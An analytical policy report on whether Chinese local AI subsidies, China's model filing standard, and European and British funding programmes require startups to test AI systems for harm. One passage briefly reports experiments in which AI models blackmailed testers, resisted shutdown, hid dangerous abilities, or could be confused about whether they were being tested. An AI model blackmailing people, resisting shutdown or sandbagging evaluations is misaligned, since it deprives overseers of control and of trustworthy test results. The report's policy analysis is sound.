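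Like the national AI fund's stake in Chaitin Tech, this money supports suppliers. It could make testing cheaper, but it does not oblige any startup to use what the suppliers sell. The same budgets cover platforms with little connection to safety, such as those that check whether software works with a particular chip. An evaluator should therefore find out what a platform does before counting the money as safety funding.

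Longgang's revised measures come closer to paying startups for safer products. The district offers a company 20% of production costs on the first sale of a new robot, and an "additional 10%" if the robot passes a safety test. A similar bonus applies to wearable devices, toys and other AI hardware. The size of the bonus is unclear from the wording. On production costs of 1 million yuan, the basic support is 200,000 yuan, and the bonus would be 100,000 yuan if the extra 10% refers to costs or 20,000 yuan if it refers to the support.

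The measures do not specify the tests, which for a robot may mostly concern collisions, batteries and wiring. Longgang also subsidises purchases of models that have either a filing or a third-party evaluation, but it does not specify what the evaluator must examine, so a firm might qualify with a model that had passed only a performance benchmark.

Beijing's 2026 compute voucher does not cover computing equipment that national authorities have declared a security risk or advised against using. This exclusion could protect startups from compromised hardware, but it does not check the safety of the models they run on it.

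### What firms must prove and when they must repay

Shanghai checks computing use closely. Applicants submit an audit report and a list of every job, with the model's size, the type and number of chips, and start and finish times to the second. In the sample form, a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 10,190 of them, about 88%. Applicants must bring the original logs to the review meeting so officials can check any entry.

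Applicants have to provide much less evidence about safety. For Shanghai's model voucher, they sign a promise to obey laws on data security, personal information, intellectual property and competition, and not to use the model in ways that endanger national security or the public. They do not have to submit test results or incident records. A city that can verify when a training job ended could presumably also verify that a red-team test took place, so administrative capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle to requiring one.

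Such general promises are common. Jiangxi's rules for computing and data vouchers require applicants to comply with data security and other policies. These terms add no new safety duty, though they may give the government another way to punish a breach. Applicants for Beijing's subsidy pledge to follow national laws and to repay the whole subsidy within six months of a demand if they break the pledge. A startup that violated China's AI rules could therefore lose its computing subsidy as well as face the regulator's penalty. Shanghai's declaration also provides for repayment, but it mainly covers false documents, duplicate subsidies and misuse of the computing power.

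Who signs the application also matters. Shenzhen's voucher for training models covers up to 50% of the cost, or 60% for startups. The guide from the city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) has a clause on science ethics and safety that names AI as a relevant field. As written, the clause applies to the applicant, which is the computing company that redeems the voucher and not its customer, the startup training the model.

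Payment lists show which parts of a policy governments use. On 27 November 2026, Hangzhou's West Lake district proposed to pay nine firms a total of 1.74 million yuan under its AI policy, according to a notice republished by 新浪网, *关于下达2025年《西湖区进一步推动人工智能产业发展的若干措施》政策资金的公示* (2026). Seven firms were to receive 100,000 yuan each for demonstration projects, one 40,000 yuan for a data competition, and one 1 million yuan for a public service platform. None of the payments was for a filing or safety work. The list covers only one district and one round, and it doesn't show whether any firm had applied for such a payment.

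### Subsidies for the OpenClaw agent

In March 2026 Chinese local governments began to subsidise OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose security problems national authorities were already discussing. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created the agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking flights and organising email. It needs access to a user's accounts and files to do this, so a badly configured copy can expose them to an attacker.

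*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that six Chinese districts published draft support packages within a week. Longgang published first, on 7 March, and Wuxi's high-tech zone in Jiangsu province followed two days later. Cheng argues that local governments are starting to compete over how many agents run in their area and how much computing they use. If so, officials would have reason to avoid security requirements that slow installation.

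None of the ten measures in Longgang's OpenClaw draft contains a security requirement. The district would subsidise platforms that install OpenClaw for free, and pay up to 40% of what a company spends on buying or building agent systems, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year. It would also reward demonstration projects in government services and health care, where an agent could reach sensitive records. Officials would, however, remove sensitive details from public data before offering it. The draft's only reference to compliance is an advice service for companies that sell abroad.

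The same district offers extra money for robots that pass a safety test, so its officials know how to write such a bonus. The OpenClaw draft may therefore reflect haste more than a settled policy against safety conditions.

*Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) describes 12 draft policies that extend to compliance and offer up to 5 million yuan. They include 500,000 yuan for projects that obtain national approval (probably a filing) and develop specialised models for uses such as industrial inspection. The draft also requires adaptation certification, least-privilege access, a ban on reading sensitive directories, and security drills.

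Least-privilege access means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that schedules maintenance, for example, would have no access to payroll files. Together with the ban on sensitive directories, this limits the damage from an attack or from an agent that misbehaves for some other reason. An inspector could check both by examining an installation's settings. Drills are harder to judge because a firm can hold one without learning much, and adaptation certification may mainly show that the software works on particular systems. All four are technical requirements for the funded system, which makes them more specific than the filing rules in most other programmes, but none is a severe-risk evaluation.

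The national warnings covered the same risks. Cheng reports that China's National Vulnerability Database warned about badly configured installations while the districts were announcing their subsidies. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* also describes regulators' warnings about the agent's access to personal data. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the national computer emergency response centre and an industry association issued security guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers on 22 March. Many installations were directly exposed to the public internet.

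These guidelines came about two weeks after the Longgang and Wuxi drafts, so either district could have added them to a final version. Longgang would have needed only one sentence making payment depend on following them. Whether either district adopted its draft, and with what changes, is unconfirmed. Wuxi's security terms therefore show only what its officials proposed, and Longgang's omission may have been temporary.

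*前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, from 前海管理局, the authority that runs Shenzhen's Qianhai zone, includes some support for OpenClaw and is not labelled a draft. It offers one-person companies and other small teams a platform with OpenClaw installation and a free trial of up to three months. None of its seven measures sets a security requirement.

Subsidies designed around one product can also outlast versions of it. Longgang's draft would run for three years, but TechWeb's *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营* (2026) reports that Tencent announced in September 2026 that it would close QClaw, its version of OpenClaw, on 24 December. A requirement such as least-privilege access would still make sense for whichever agent a startup used next.

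## Check what China's model filing tests

Many safety conditions in Chinese subsidy rules require a filing, so their value depends on what the filing tests. Most of the tests check whether a model avoids content the state forbids. Others cover data handling and ordinary security, but none evaluates severe risks.

### Which startups have to file

The filing requirement comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing. The measures don't define which services these are, but a chatbot open to everyone would almost certainly be one of them.

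A startup whose product calls a filed model only has to register. It doesn't have to submit its own safety assessment report, so it relies heavily on its supplier's tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives 439 filed and 233 registered for June 2025, so registrations have grown faster than filings. In September and October 2026, 224 services registered and 133 filed.

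Some uses need neither procedure. The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A startup could train a powerful model for its own staff, or sell it only abroad, without filing. *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) suggests that products for businesses, security tools and scientific research may also be exempt.

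The measures do not mention releasing model weights, the numbers needed to run a model on one's own computer. They define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programmable interface. A startup that only published its weights might therefore not have to file, although a company that built a public chatbot on them would. This is an inference from the wording, and the regulator may read it differently. If the inference is right, the filing misses one way dangerous abilities could spread, since people who download a model can often train it to stop refusing requests.

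### From application to filing number

Suppose a startup in Guangzhou has trained a model for a public travel chatbot. According to Guangzhou's filing guide, the startup first reports to the provincial internet office and receives a form. It then assesses its own model and prepares a safety assessment report, a service agreement, a privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with the service's additional moderation and one without.

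Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the startup corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits them. If it passes, the application goes to the national regulator for another document review and a technical review. A startup that fails at this stage has to start a new filing. The guide gives no questions or pass marks for either official test.

Other national bodies may also take part. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that several national authorities reviewed Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant after the city recommended it. The assistant went through a filing even though it uses a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. A startup that builds on somebody else's model should therefore check which procedure applies before planning its release.

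### The standard and its pass marks

The startup can find detailed tests for its own assessment in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but according to its introduction it supports the management of filings, so ignoring it would probably be risky.

DeepSeek, iFlytek, Kuaishou and 01.AI helped draft the standard, and state investors have put money into all four or their subsidiaries. Companies often help write technical standards because they know which tests are practical, but they also have a reason to keep the tests cheap.

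The standard lists 31 risks. The startup writes at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that concern forbidden or discriminatory content and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also use keywords or a classification model to check answers to at least 1,000 questions. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and 90% must pass each check.

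Two more sets of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse. The second contains questions it should answer, about subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. When tested on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a startup from passing with a model that refuses every question about politics. For a specialised model, the second set can leave out topics unrelated to its field, but the model should then refuse questions about them.

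The startup must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must pass a manual check. Automated checks cover a tenth of the data and have a pass mark of 98%.

The table applies five of these tests to invented results for the travel chatbot.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
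|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items | At least 3,840 acceptable | 3,872 (96.8%) | Pass |
| Answers, manual check | 1,000 questions | At least 900 acceptable | 931 (93.1%) | Pass |
| Answers, automated check | 1,000 questions | At least 900 acceptable | 912 (91.2%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 285 refused | 291 (97%) | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 15 refused | 24 (8%) | Fail |

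The startup's model fails the output assessment because it has to meet every pass mark. To pass, it must answer at least nine more of the harmless questions and can lose only six refusals in the other set.

### How much the pass marks prove

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing. A startup therefore can't meet it just by adding a word filter, and will probably have to change the model itself. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples of safe answers, and assessors look for records of this. This is the best reason to think that a filing condition could lead to alignment training, though mostly training to avoid the listed kinds of content.

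However, the pass mark applies to all the risks combined. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 questions concern misuse of personal information. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could fail all ten and still pass, because the standard allows 100 failures in total. An evaluator should therefore ask for the score on each risk.

The startup also writes its own test questions, so a score of 93% at one company may be a worse result than 91% at another with harder questions. The standard does not require the startup to keep these questions out of its training data. Official tests could correct for both problems if officials use questions the startup has never seen.

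Enforcement may be another weakness. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, considers it unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese AI companies compete so hard and update their models so often.

### Which kinds of safety the tests cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups, which mostly concern content control and ordinary reliability and security.

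| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Main kind of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography | Content control |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender, age or health | Content control, with some protection for users |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | Ordinary reliability and security |
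| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, misuse of personal information, harm to health | Ordinary reliability and security |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or useless answers in medicine or finance | Ordinary reliability |

More than half of the risks are in the first two groups, which also require the most questions per risk. CSET said of an earlier version of the standard that some of its risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are widely recognised internationally, but that its guidance on questions about Chinese politics and history is specific to China's censored internet.

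None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. A tester could put a question about explosives under terrorism or harm to health, but the standard doesn't require one. Even that question would only show whether the model gave an unacceptable answer, not how much it could help someone who got around its refusals. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for some severe risks, because one set of working instructions could cause great harm.

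Several requirements outside the question tests are ordinary security work. The startup must look for backdoors in the model, audit the code it uses, monitor for malicious inputs and separate its training systems from those that serve users. It also needs people's consent to train on their personal information. Assessors check for this consent in at least 1,000 relevant items, or a tenth of them. These safety practices are useful and could make a dangerous model harder to steal, but they do not show whether the model is dangerous.

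### What happens after approval

The startup must display the model's name and filing number in its product. Under the standard, it should also update its keyword list every week and its test questions every month, and do its own reassessment of the model after each important update. The regulator's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one filed service. The notice doesn't define what counts as a change, but companies probably updated many more models than that without amending their filings.

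The 2023 measures also require providers to report some incidents. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with its service. If a startup found a dangerous ability in an internal test, before anyone had misused it, neither duty would clearly apply.

Officials can inspect a service and ask about its training data and algorithms. They can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service, depending on the violation. The regulator also ran campaigns against AI misuse in 2025, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026). To tell whether a filing still reflects a startup's conduct, an evaluator would need its latest reassessment and the date of its last major model update.

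### What incubators add

Incubators could help startups prepare for these tests. The Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, also known as Mosu Space, is well placed to do so because it houses many of the city's model developers. Shanghai had 213 filed services by 11 November 2026, according to 财联社's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

The centre's legal help covers part of the standard. Shanghai Daily's *New legal service platform to safeguard AI firms at key incubator* reports that local prosecutors opened a service there to advise on data rights, intellectual property and trade secrets, and appointed a deputy legal director for the centre. The head of one resident company, Midu, expected the service to help most with data privacy. All these subjects appear among the 31 risks, so the advice could help a startup write its privacy policy or check its rights to training data.

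The article does not mention help with filings or model tests. Startups might hesitate to show prosecutors evidence of a serious mistake. An incubator that wants its startups to discuss incidents openly might do better with an adviser who can't prosecute them.

The centre's approach is spreading. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's foundation model hub expands to meet demand* (2025) describes ten new sites in the same district. One offers incentives, computing support and other resources comparable to those at the original centre, but the description doesn't mention safety testing. Another focuses on models from the developer MiniMax. If startups there simply call MiniMax's models, most will only need to register, and MiniMax's tests will matter more than their own.

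Some residents may need neither procedure for their main product. According to the Shanghai government, Emotionhelper, a company at the original centre, has a device that uses brain signals and AI to assess the risk of depression and anxiety. Hospitals have already tried it. A mistake could harm a patient, but the filing rules probably don't apply if the device only measures people's condition and generates no content for the public. Medical regulators would have to check it instead.

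### Faster filings in Beijing

Beijing gives companies one-to-one guidance on filings. GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the guidance cut the average filing time from four months to two. By February 2026, the city had helped with 54 filings and 43 registrations.

Better preparation could explain the whole reduction. A startup that submits weak documents or fails the provincial test has to make corrections and reapply, so good advice could save weeks without changing any test. The national regulator also does its own review, so Beijing can't lower the final standard alone.

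But city officials have a reason to make their own review easier. Beijing publicises its lead over other cities, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put its share at 30% of the country's filed models. Guidance could also teach startups to pass the test without making their models safer, for example by showing them which questions officials usually ask. Or the time may have fallen because the city hired more reviewers, in which case the guidance contributed less to the drop.

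An average waiting time can't distinguish these explanations, but other records could.

| Record | If startups prepare better | If officials are more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on first submission, with equally hard official questions | Rise | Stay about the same |
| Faults remaining in approved models | Stay the same or fall | Rise |
| Share of Beijing's applications that fail the national review | Stays the same or falls | Rises, unless national reviewers are also more lenient |

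The questions need to be equally hard but unfamiliar, since coaching on known questions would also raise scores. The city could also compare guided and unguided startups that applied in the same months, but the two groups would probably differ in other ways. Startups that ask for help may have less experience or be the most eager to comply. If more startups wanted guidance than the city could help, it could assign places by lottery, which would make the comparison much fairer.

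### National benchmarks and severe risks

Chinese state bodies have begun to build safety benchmarks beyond the filing, but the two described here are not binding.

| Document or benchmark | Status | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, 2023 | Binding on providers of public services | No specific test |
| Filing standard, 2025 | Recommended, and used to support filings | None among its 31 risks |
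| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, 2025 | Voluntary industry test led by a state institute | Has a "frontier" category |
| Industry ministry's benchmark, 2026 | In preparation in mid-2026 | None among its six main categories |

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs the AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 other organisations. The academy reports that the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. One part tests coding models with more than 15,000 items that include malicious instructions. This comes closer to an evaluation of cyberattack risk than anything in the filing standard, though a model that refuses malicious instructions may still have the ability to carry them out. The 2025 version added the "frontier" category. That name could cover anything from deception to new kinds of product, so an evaluator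 would need to look at the tests to see what they measure.

In mid-2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts for another benchmark, the South China Morning Post reported. Its main categories are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five groups, the same numbers as the filing standard, which the centre helped to draft, so it probably reuses the standard's list. It may still test those risks better, because it combines automated stress tests with human oversight and includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

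The academy's 2026 report gives more weight to severe risks than either the measures or the standard. It recounts experiments in which AI models blackmailed testers or resisted being shut down. It also describes tests for dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology that a model might hide, and ways to confuse a model about whether it is being tested. Companies can ignore this advice from a research institute, just as they can decline to sign the voluntary safety commitments the academy helped draft.

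The government could probably make such tests part of the filing without a new law, because the 2023 measures require a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and leave its contents to other documents. Officials could add severe-risk evaluations to the standard and require them from developers of the most capable models. The exemptions would remain, so a startup that used such a model only internally would not have to run the evaluations.

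## Compare the terms of public programmes in other countries

European governments also give AI startups free computing, grants and investment, but the terms rarely require them to test their AI for harm. Startups applying for computing face the fewest questions about safety. Those applying for grants or equity investment often face at least one, but they usually decide what evidence to offer. None of the conditions described here requires a severe-risk evaluation.

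Programmes outside Europe may have stronger or weaker conditions than the European ones, so an evaluator would have to read each programme's terms separately. These programmes include India's IndiaAI Mission, South Korea's sovereign model competition, Japan's GENIAC programme, Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, and the computing and small-business grants of the United States.

### Hopes, conditions and general law

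A funder can state an aim without making it a condition of support. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the public body behind Europe's shared supercomputers, wrote that its 2025 computing call "aims to support ethical artificial intelligence". But EuroHPC JU (2025) lists only three criteria for choosing projects: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. None of them specifically covers ethics, though a reviewer who found a project unethical might mark it down for impact.

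A funding condition may be real but add nothing to what the law already requires, as with China's filing bonuses. In Europe, the main law to check is the EU's AI Act. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and apply whether or not a provider has a subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, require developers to document or disclose certain information.

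The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that most risk-management initiatives are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. A subsidy conditional on testing would therefore often create a duty that the startup didn't already have.

### The main programmes

The European Innovation Council (EIC), part of the EU's research and innovation programme Horizon Europe, gives startups grants and buys shares in them. AI Factories, which are centres built around EuroHPC supercomputers, offer companies computing and advice. In Britain, the AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the national supply of AI computing, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, handles some applications to use it.

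| Programme | Support | Recipients | Safety condition | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | Free computing | AI startups and other small firms | None among the general user duties | Reviewers check eligibility and technical fit | No safety penalty among the general duties |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026 | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC computing for a year | One company or company-led consortium | "Full alignment" with the AI Act | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
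| Horizon Europe grants, 2026–27 | Research and innovation grants | Companies, universities and others | Ethics requirements written for the project | Ethics reviewers | Possible exclusion from later grants |
| EIC generative AI challenge, 2024 | A share of €50 million | Mainly small firms that develop models | Robust development, with attention to safety, security and ethics | Not in the call | Not in the call |
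| EIC STEP Scale Up, 2025 | €10–30 million in equity | Companies with up to 499 employees | Jury asks whether the firm developed and assessed its technology safely | A jury, then the fund's adviser | The fund can refuse to invest; later remedies depend on the contract |
| UK AIRR, UKRI's call | Time on national supercomputers | Projects that UKRI selects | None specific; UKRI looks for concerns about "compliance" | UKRI and its delivery partner | Depends on the award terms |

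The two rows that look empty may be incomplete, because a call or an announcement can leave out checks and penalties that appear in the contract. An evaluator should ask the winners for their agreements before concluding that a condition has no check or penalty.

### Free computing from AI Factories

AI startups can use AI Factories for free through three types of access. Playground access is for small experiments, Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU hours with approval in four working days, and Large Scale is for anything bigger, according to LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. With 50,000 GPU hours, a startup could run 64 GPUs for about a month. Industrial users together can have up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time, according to a presentation by EuroHPC JU (2025).

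EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises small firms access within two working days. Staff check only that the applicant is eligible and that the project will work on the machine, and accept applicants in order of arrival. The startup has to write a report once the allocation ends. EuroHPC JU also expects users of AI Factories in general to acknowledge the computing resources in publications and contribute to events.

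The lack of a safety review is reasonable for Playground, since a startup trying out a model for a month on a few chips is unlikely to create a new severe risk. It is harder to justify for Large Scale, where a company could train a much more capable system and reviewers already spend more time on each application.

An earlier EuroHPC call for AI projects shows that safety can matter little even when experts review an application. Under its rules (EuroHPC JU, 2024), two independent experts scored each proposal out of five on each of the same three criteria as in 2025. A proposal needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total.

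Suppose reviewers gave a chatbot developer 4.5 points for excellence, 4 for innovation and impact, and 4.5 for implementation, then took 1.5 points off implementation because its work plan had no safety testing. The developer would have 3 for implementation and 11.5 in total, and would still pass. The lower score would not put it at a disadvantage, because EuroHPC gave computing to passing proposals in order of arrival. For the same reason, an excellent testing plan helped a startup's application only if its score was close to the minimum.

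These rules did restrict how companies used the results. Applicants promised not to use them for military purposes. They also had to submit a final report within three months of the project's end, and if they didn't, EuroHPC could reject future proposals from any member of the group.

EuroHPC could use the final report to add a safety condition without delaying access to the computing. It could ask startups which harms they tested for, what they found and whether any incidents occurred. It already had a penalty for failing to submit the report and the right to publish it a year after the allocation ended. Startups could still give vague or false answers, so EuroHPC would need to check some answers against test records.

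The 2025 presentation indicates that EuroHPC accepts applications from winners of EIC Accelerator challenges without further evaluation. Any safety check on their projects therefore has to come from the EIC.

### A competition to build a frontier model

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge puts the most weight on performance. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), a single winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) requires the model to have at least 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and applicants to have already developed models with more than 100 billion. The announcement also requires open weights and "full alignment" with the AI Act.

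These are entry requirements, and the judges may also have scored safety. Applicants had to read a separate guide, and an evaluator should look there for the scoring rules before saying the competition rewards performance alone.

The condition that startups comply with the AI Act creates few new duties, because a company that releases a general-purpose model in the EU has to obey the Act anyway. The condition might make compliance easier to enforce if the Commission can take back computing time during the year. The amount of testing it requires depends on which part of the Act applies.

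The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation, and open-source developers are exempt from some of this.

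The winner's choice of design could decide which rules apply. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are pieces of text and active parameters are those the model uses for each token. A conventional model uses all of its parameters every time. If it had 400 billion and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, training would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well over the threshold.

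But the Commission favours mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If 30 billion parameters were active for each token, the same training would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. Both models would meet the competition's minimum size. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, so the second developer might still face the stricter rules. Even so, "full alignment" could mean extensive testing for severe risks or hardly any.

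The organisers could have removed this uncertainty by requiring the winner, as a condition of the subsidy, to meet the demanding systemic-risk duties regardless of how much computing its model used.

In June 2026, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn was one of the companies that reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so it has had at least some contact with research on severe risks, but that isn't evidence about how it will test its own model.

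The requirement for open weights could also work against safety. If EUROPA found shortly before release that its model could help with serious cyberattacks, a cautious developer might want to keep the weights private. Doing so would break a term of the consortium's award unless its agreement allows an exception, so an evaluator should check for one.

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, has a similar competition called *Next Frontier AI*. It seeks approaches that could fundamentally surpass the capabilities of today's systems, and it runs for 24 months in three stages. This structure would suit a safety condition, because SPRIND could ask for test results at the end of a stage, when teams still want to reach the next one. How SPRIND scores teams between stages therefore matters more than whether its opening announcement mentions safety.

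### An ethics review that changes the contract

Horizon Europe has the strongest procedure of the programmes compared here, because an outside reviewer can add a requirement to a particular startup's contract. The general rules for 2026–27 (European Commission, *Horizon Europe*, May 2026 version) require every applicant to complete an ethics self-assessment. A project that raises ethical issues must also go through an ethics review before the Commission authorises the money. The reviewers' requirements become "ethics deliverables", which the recipient must produce under the grant agreement.

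The self-assessment asks whether the project will develop, deploy or use AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*, a guide from the European Society of Endocrinology. Applicants who answer yes must explain any ethical concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address them.

A startup applying for a grant for software that ranks job applicants might say in its self-assessment that the software could treat older people unfairly. The reviewers could then make a bias test one of the deliverables, with a due date, and the Commission could check whether the startup had submitted it. Chinese subsidy rules rarely give individual startups a safety task like this.

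The procedure is less suited to severe risks. A startup building an AI agent for network maintenance might write a careful answer about employees' privacy and never mention that the agent could break into networks. A question about human rights and values doesn't clearly cover that risk. The reviewers might notice the omission, depending on their expertise. The rules' examples of deliverables are opinions from ethics committees and authorisations that national or EU law already requires, so some deliverables may only show that the startup obeyed the law.

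Horizon Europe also has a security procedure for projects with classified or sensitive information. The Commission can require a project to appoint a security officer, set up an advisory board or limit the detail in its publications. If a startup's tests revealed how to use its model for an attack, these powers could help keep the method private. But the procedure applies to sensitive information and does not oblige a startup to find out whether its model has dangerous abilities.

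Safety has little influence on which projects win. The Commission scores excellence, impact and implementation, with the same minimum scores as the EuroHPC call. "Assessment of risks" is a small part of implementation, and could mean delays and budget problems as easily as harm from the product. When the Commission ranks proposals for innovation actions, the grants for turning research into products, it gives impact one and a half times the weight of implementation.

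A missed deliverable could cost a startup later EU funding, because the rules bar applicants that have shown "significant deficiencies" in meeting their main obligations under an earlier EU grant. A startup that hoped for more EU money would therefore have good reason to submit its deliverables on time, though the Commission might not regard one late bias report as a failure of a main obligation.

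### A direct safety condition from 2024

The EIC once wrote a safety condition specifically for companies that develop generative AI. *Human Centric Generative AI made in Europe*, from the EU's research project database CORDIS, describes a 2024 challenge with a budget of €50 million. The EIC sought models at least equal to the most powerful in the world, and smaller ones that could compete in specific fields. Companies had to develop any technology under the challenge "in a robust manner", with specific attention to safety, security and ethics in future applications.

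This is a technical requirement for the funded system and is worded as mandatory, but it is very hard to enforce. A startup could hold two meetings, write a policy and claim to have paid attention to safety, and the call sets no test, deadline or pass mark for checking that claim.

The same call has a much more exact rule about ownership. It excludes grant recipients controlled directly or indirectly by certain foreign countries or by companies established there, and lists the groups of countries exempt from the exclusion. An official could decide most cases from a company's ownership records. Shanghai's voucher rules similarly require close checks on computing use but only general promises about safe conduct.

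The challenge also expected models to comply with the AI Act while it was still a draft. This had some value in 2024, because startups were being asked to prepare for duties that the law didn't yet impose. The same term would add much less to a call today. A funder that wants its terms to go further than the law has to update them as the law changes.

Ethics reviewers could have turned the vague condition, "attention to safety", into a clear duty for the startup by requiring a deliverable, such as a red-team report before release. An evaluator could check whether they did by asking the winners for the list of deliverables in their grant agreements.

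### A jury that asks about safety

The European Innovation Council (EIC) asks companies about safety before making its larger investments. Its STEP Scale Up scheme, described in the *EIC Work Programme 2025* (2025), buys shares worth €10–30 million in companies working on strategic technologies, including AI, and had an indicative budget of €300 million for 2025. Each company submits a business plan and a slide presentation, and a jury of up to six people interviews those that are eligible.

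Under one criterion, the jury considers whether the company developed its technology in a safe, secure and reliable way, and whether anyone has adequately assessed, validated or certified it. The company must satisfy every criterion, so the jury could reject an otherwise excellent AI startup for poor testing. This criterion therefore has more force than a deduction in the EuroHPC scoring, where strong marks elsewhere can offset a weakness.

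However, the question appears under "technological feasibility", and juries use the same criteria for batteries, medicines and AI. Some members may read the question as asking whether the product works, so a startup with good benchmark scores might satisfy them without any testing for misuse. Juries also ask about the main risks and how the company will reduce them, but their examples are technological, market, financial and regulatory risks.

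If the jury approves, the EIC Fund's adviser examines the company in more detail and the fund negotiates an agreement. The fund would be in a fairly strong position to ask for regular safety tests. The company has to seek a funding round at least three to five times the size of the EIC's contribution, so the fund could supply up to a third of the money. That is a far larger share than state investors had in DeepSeek's first round. Applicants also have to show that private investors won't provide the full amount, which suggests that many could not easily refuse the EIC's terms.

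The fund already uses this position to protect other interests. It must ensure that companies keep most of their value, including their intellectual property, in the EU or associated countries, and it can add safeguards for individual companies. The scheme's published terms contain no comparable requirement for a company to test its next model. A jury that asked good questions in 2025 might therefore have no influence over a much more capable system that the company released two years later.

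Private investors may limit what the fund can demand. Before a company applies, at least one investor must provisionally commit 20% or more of the planned round. If that investor thought a safety term would delay the product, it could press the company to look for money elsewhere.

### Computing and grants in Britain

British startups can each apply for up to 1 million GPU hours on national supercomputers through Sovereign AI, a government unit that supports AI companies. That is enough to run 512 GPUs for almost 12 weeks. The unit gives access to a small number of companies that it considers strategically significant.

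Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU hours in total, or roughly 335,000 hours per application. The unit also announced that it would double the computing available to startups. With so many applicants for a few places, it could favour those with good safety practices and still allocate all its computing. But some of the best startups might buy private computing instead if the conditions were too burdensome.

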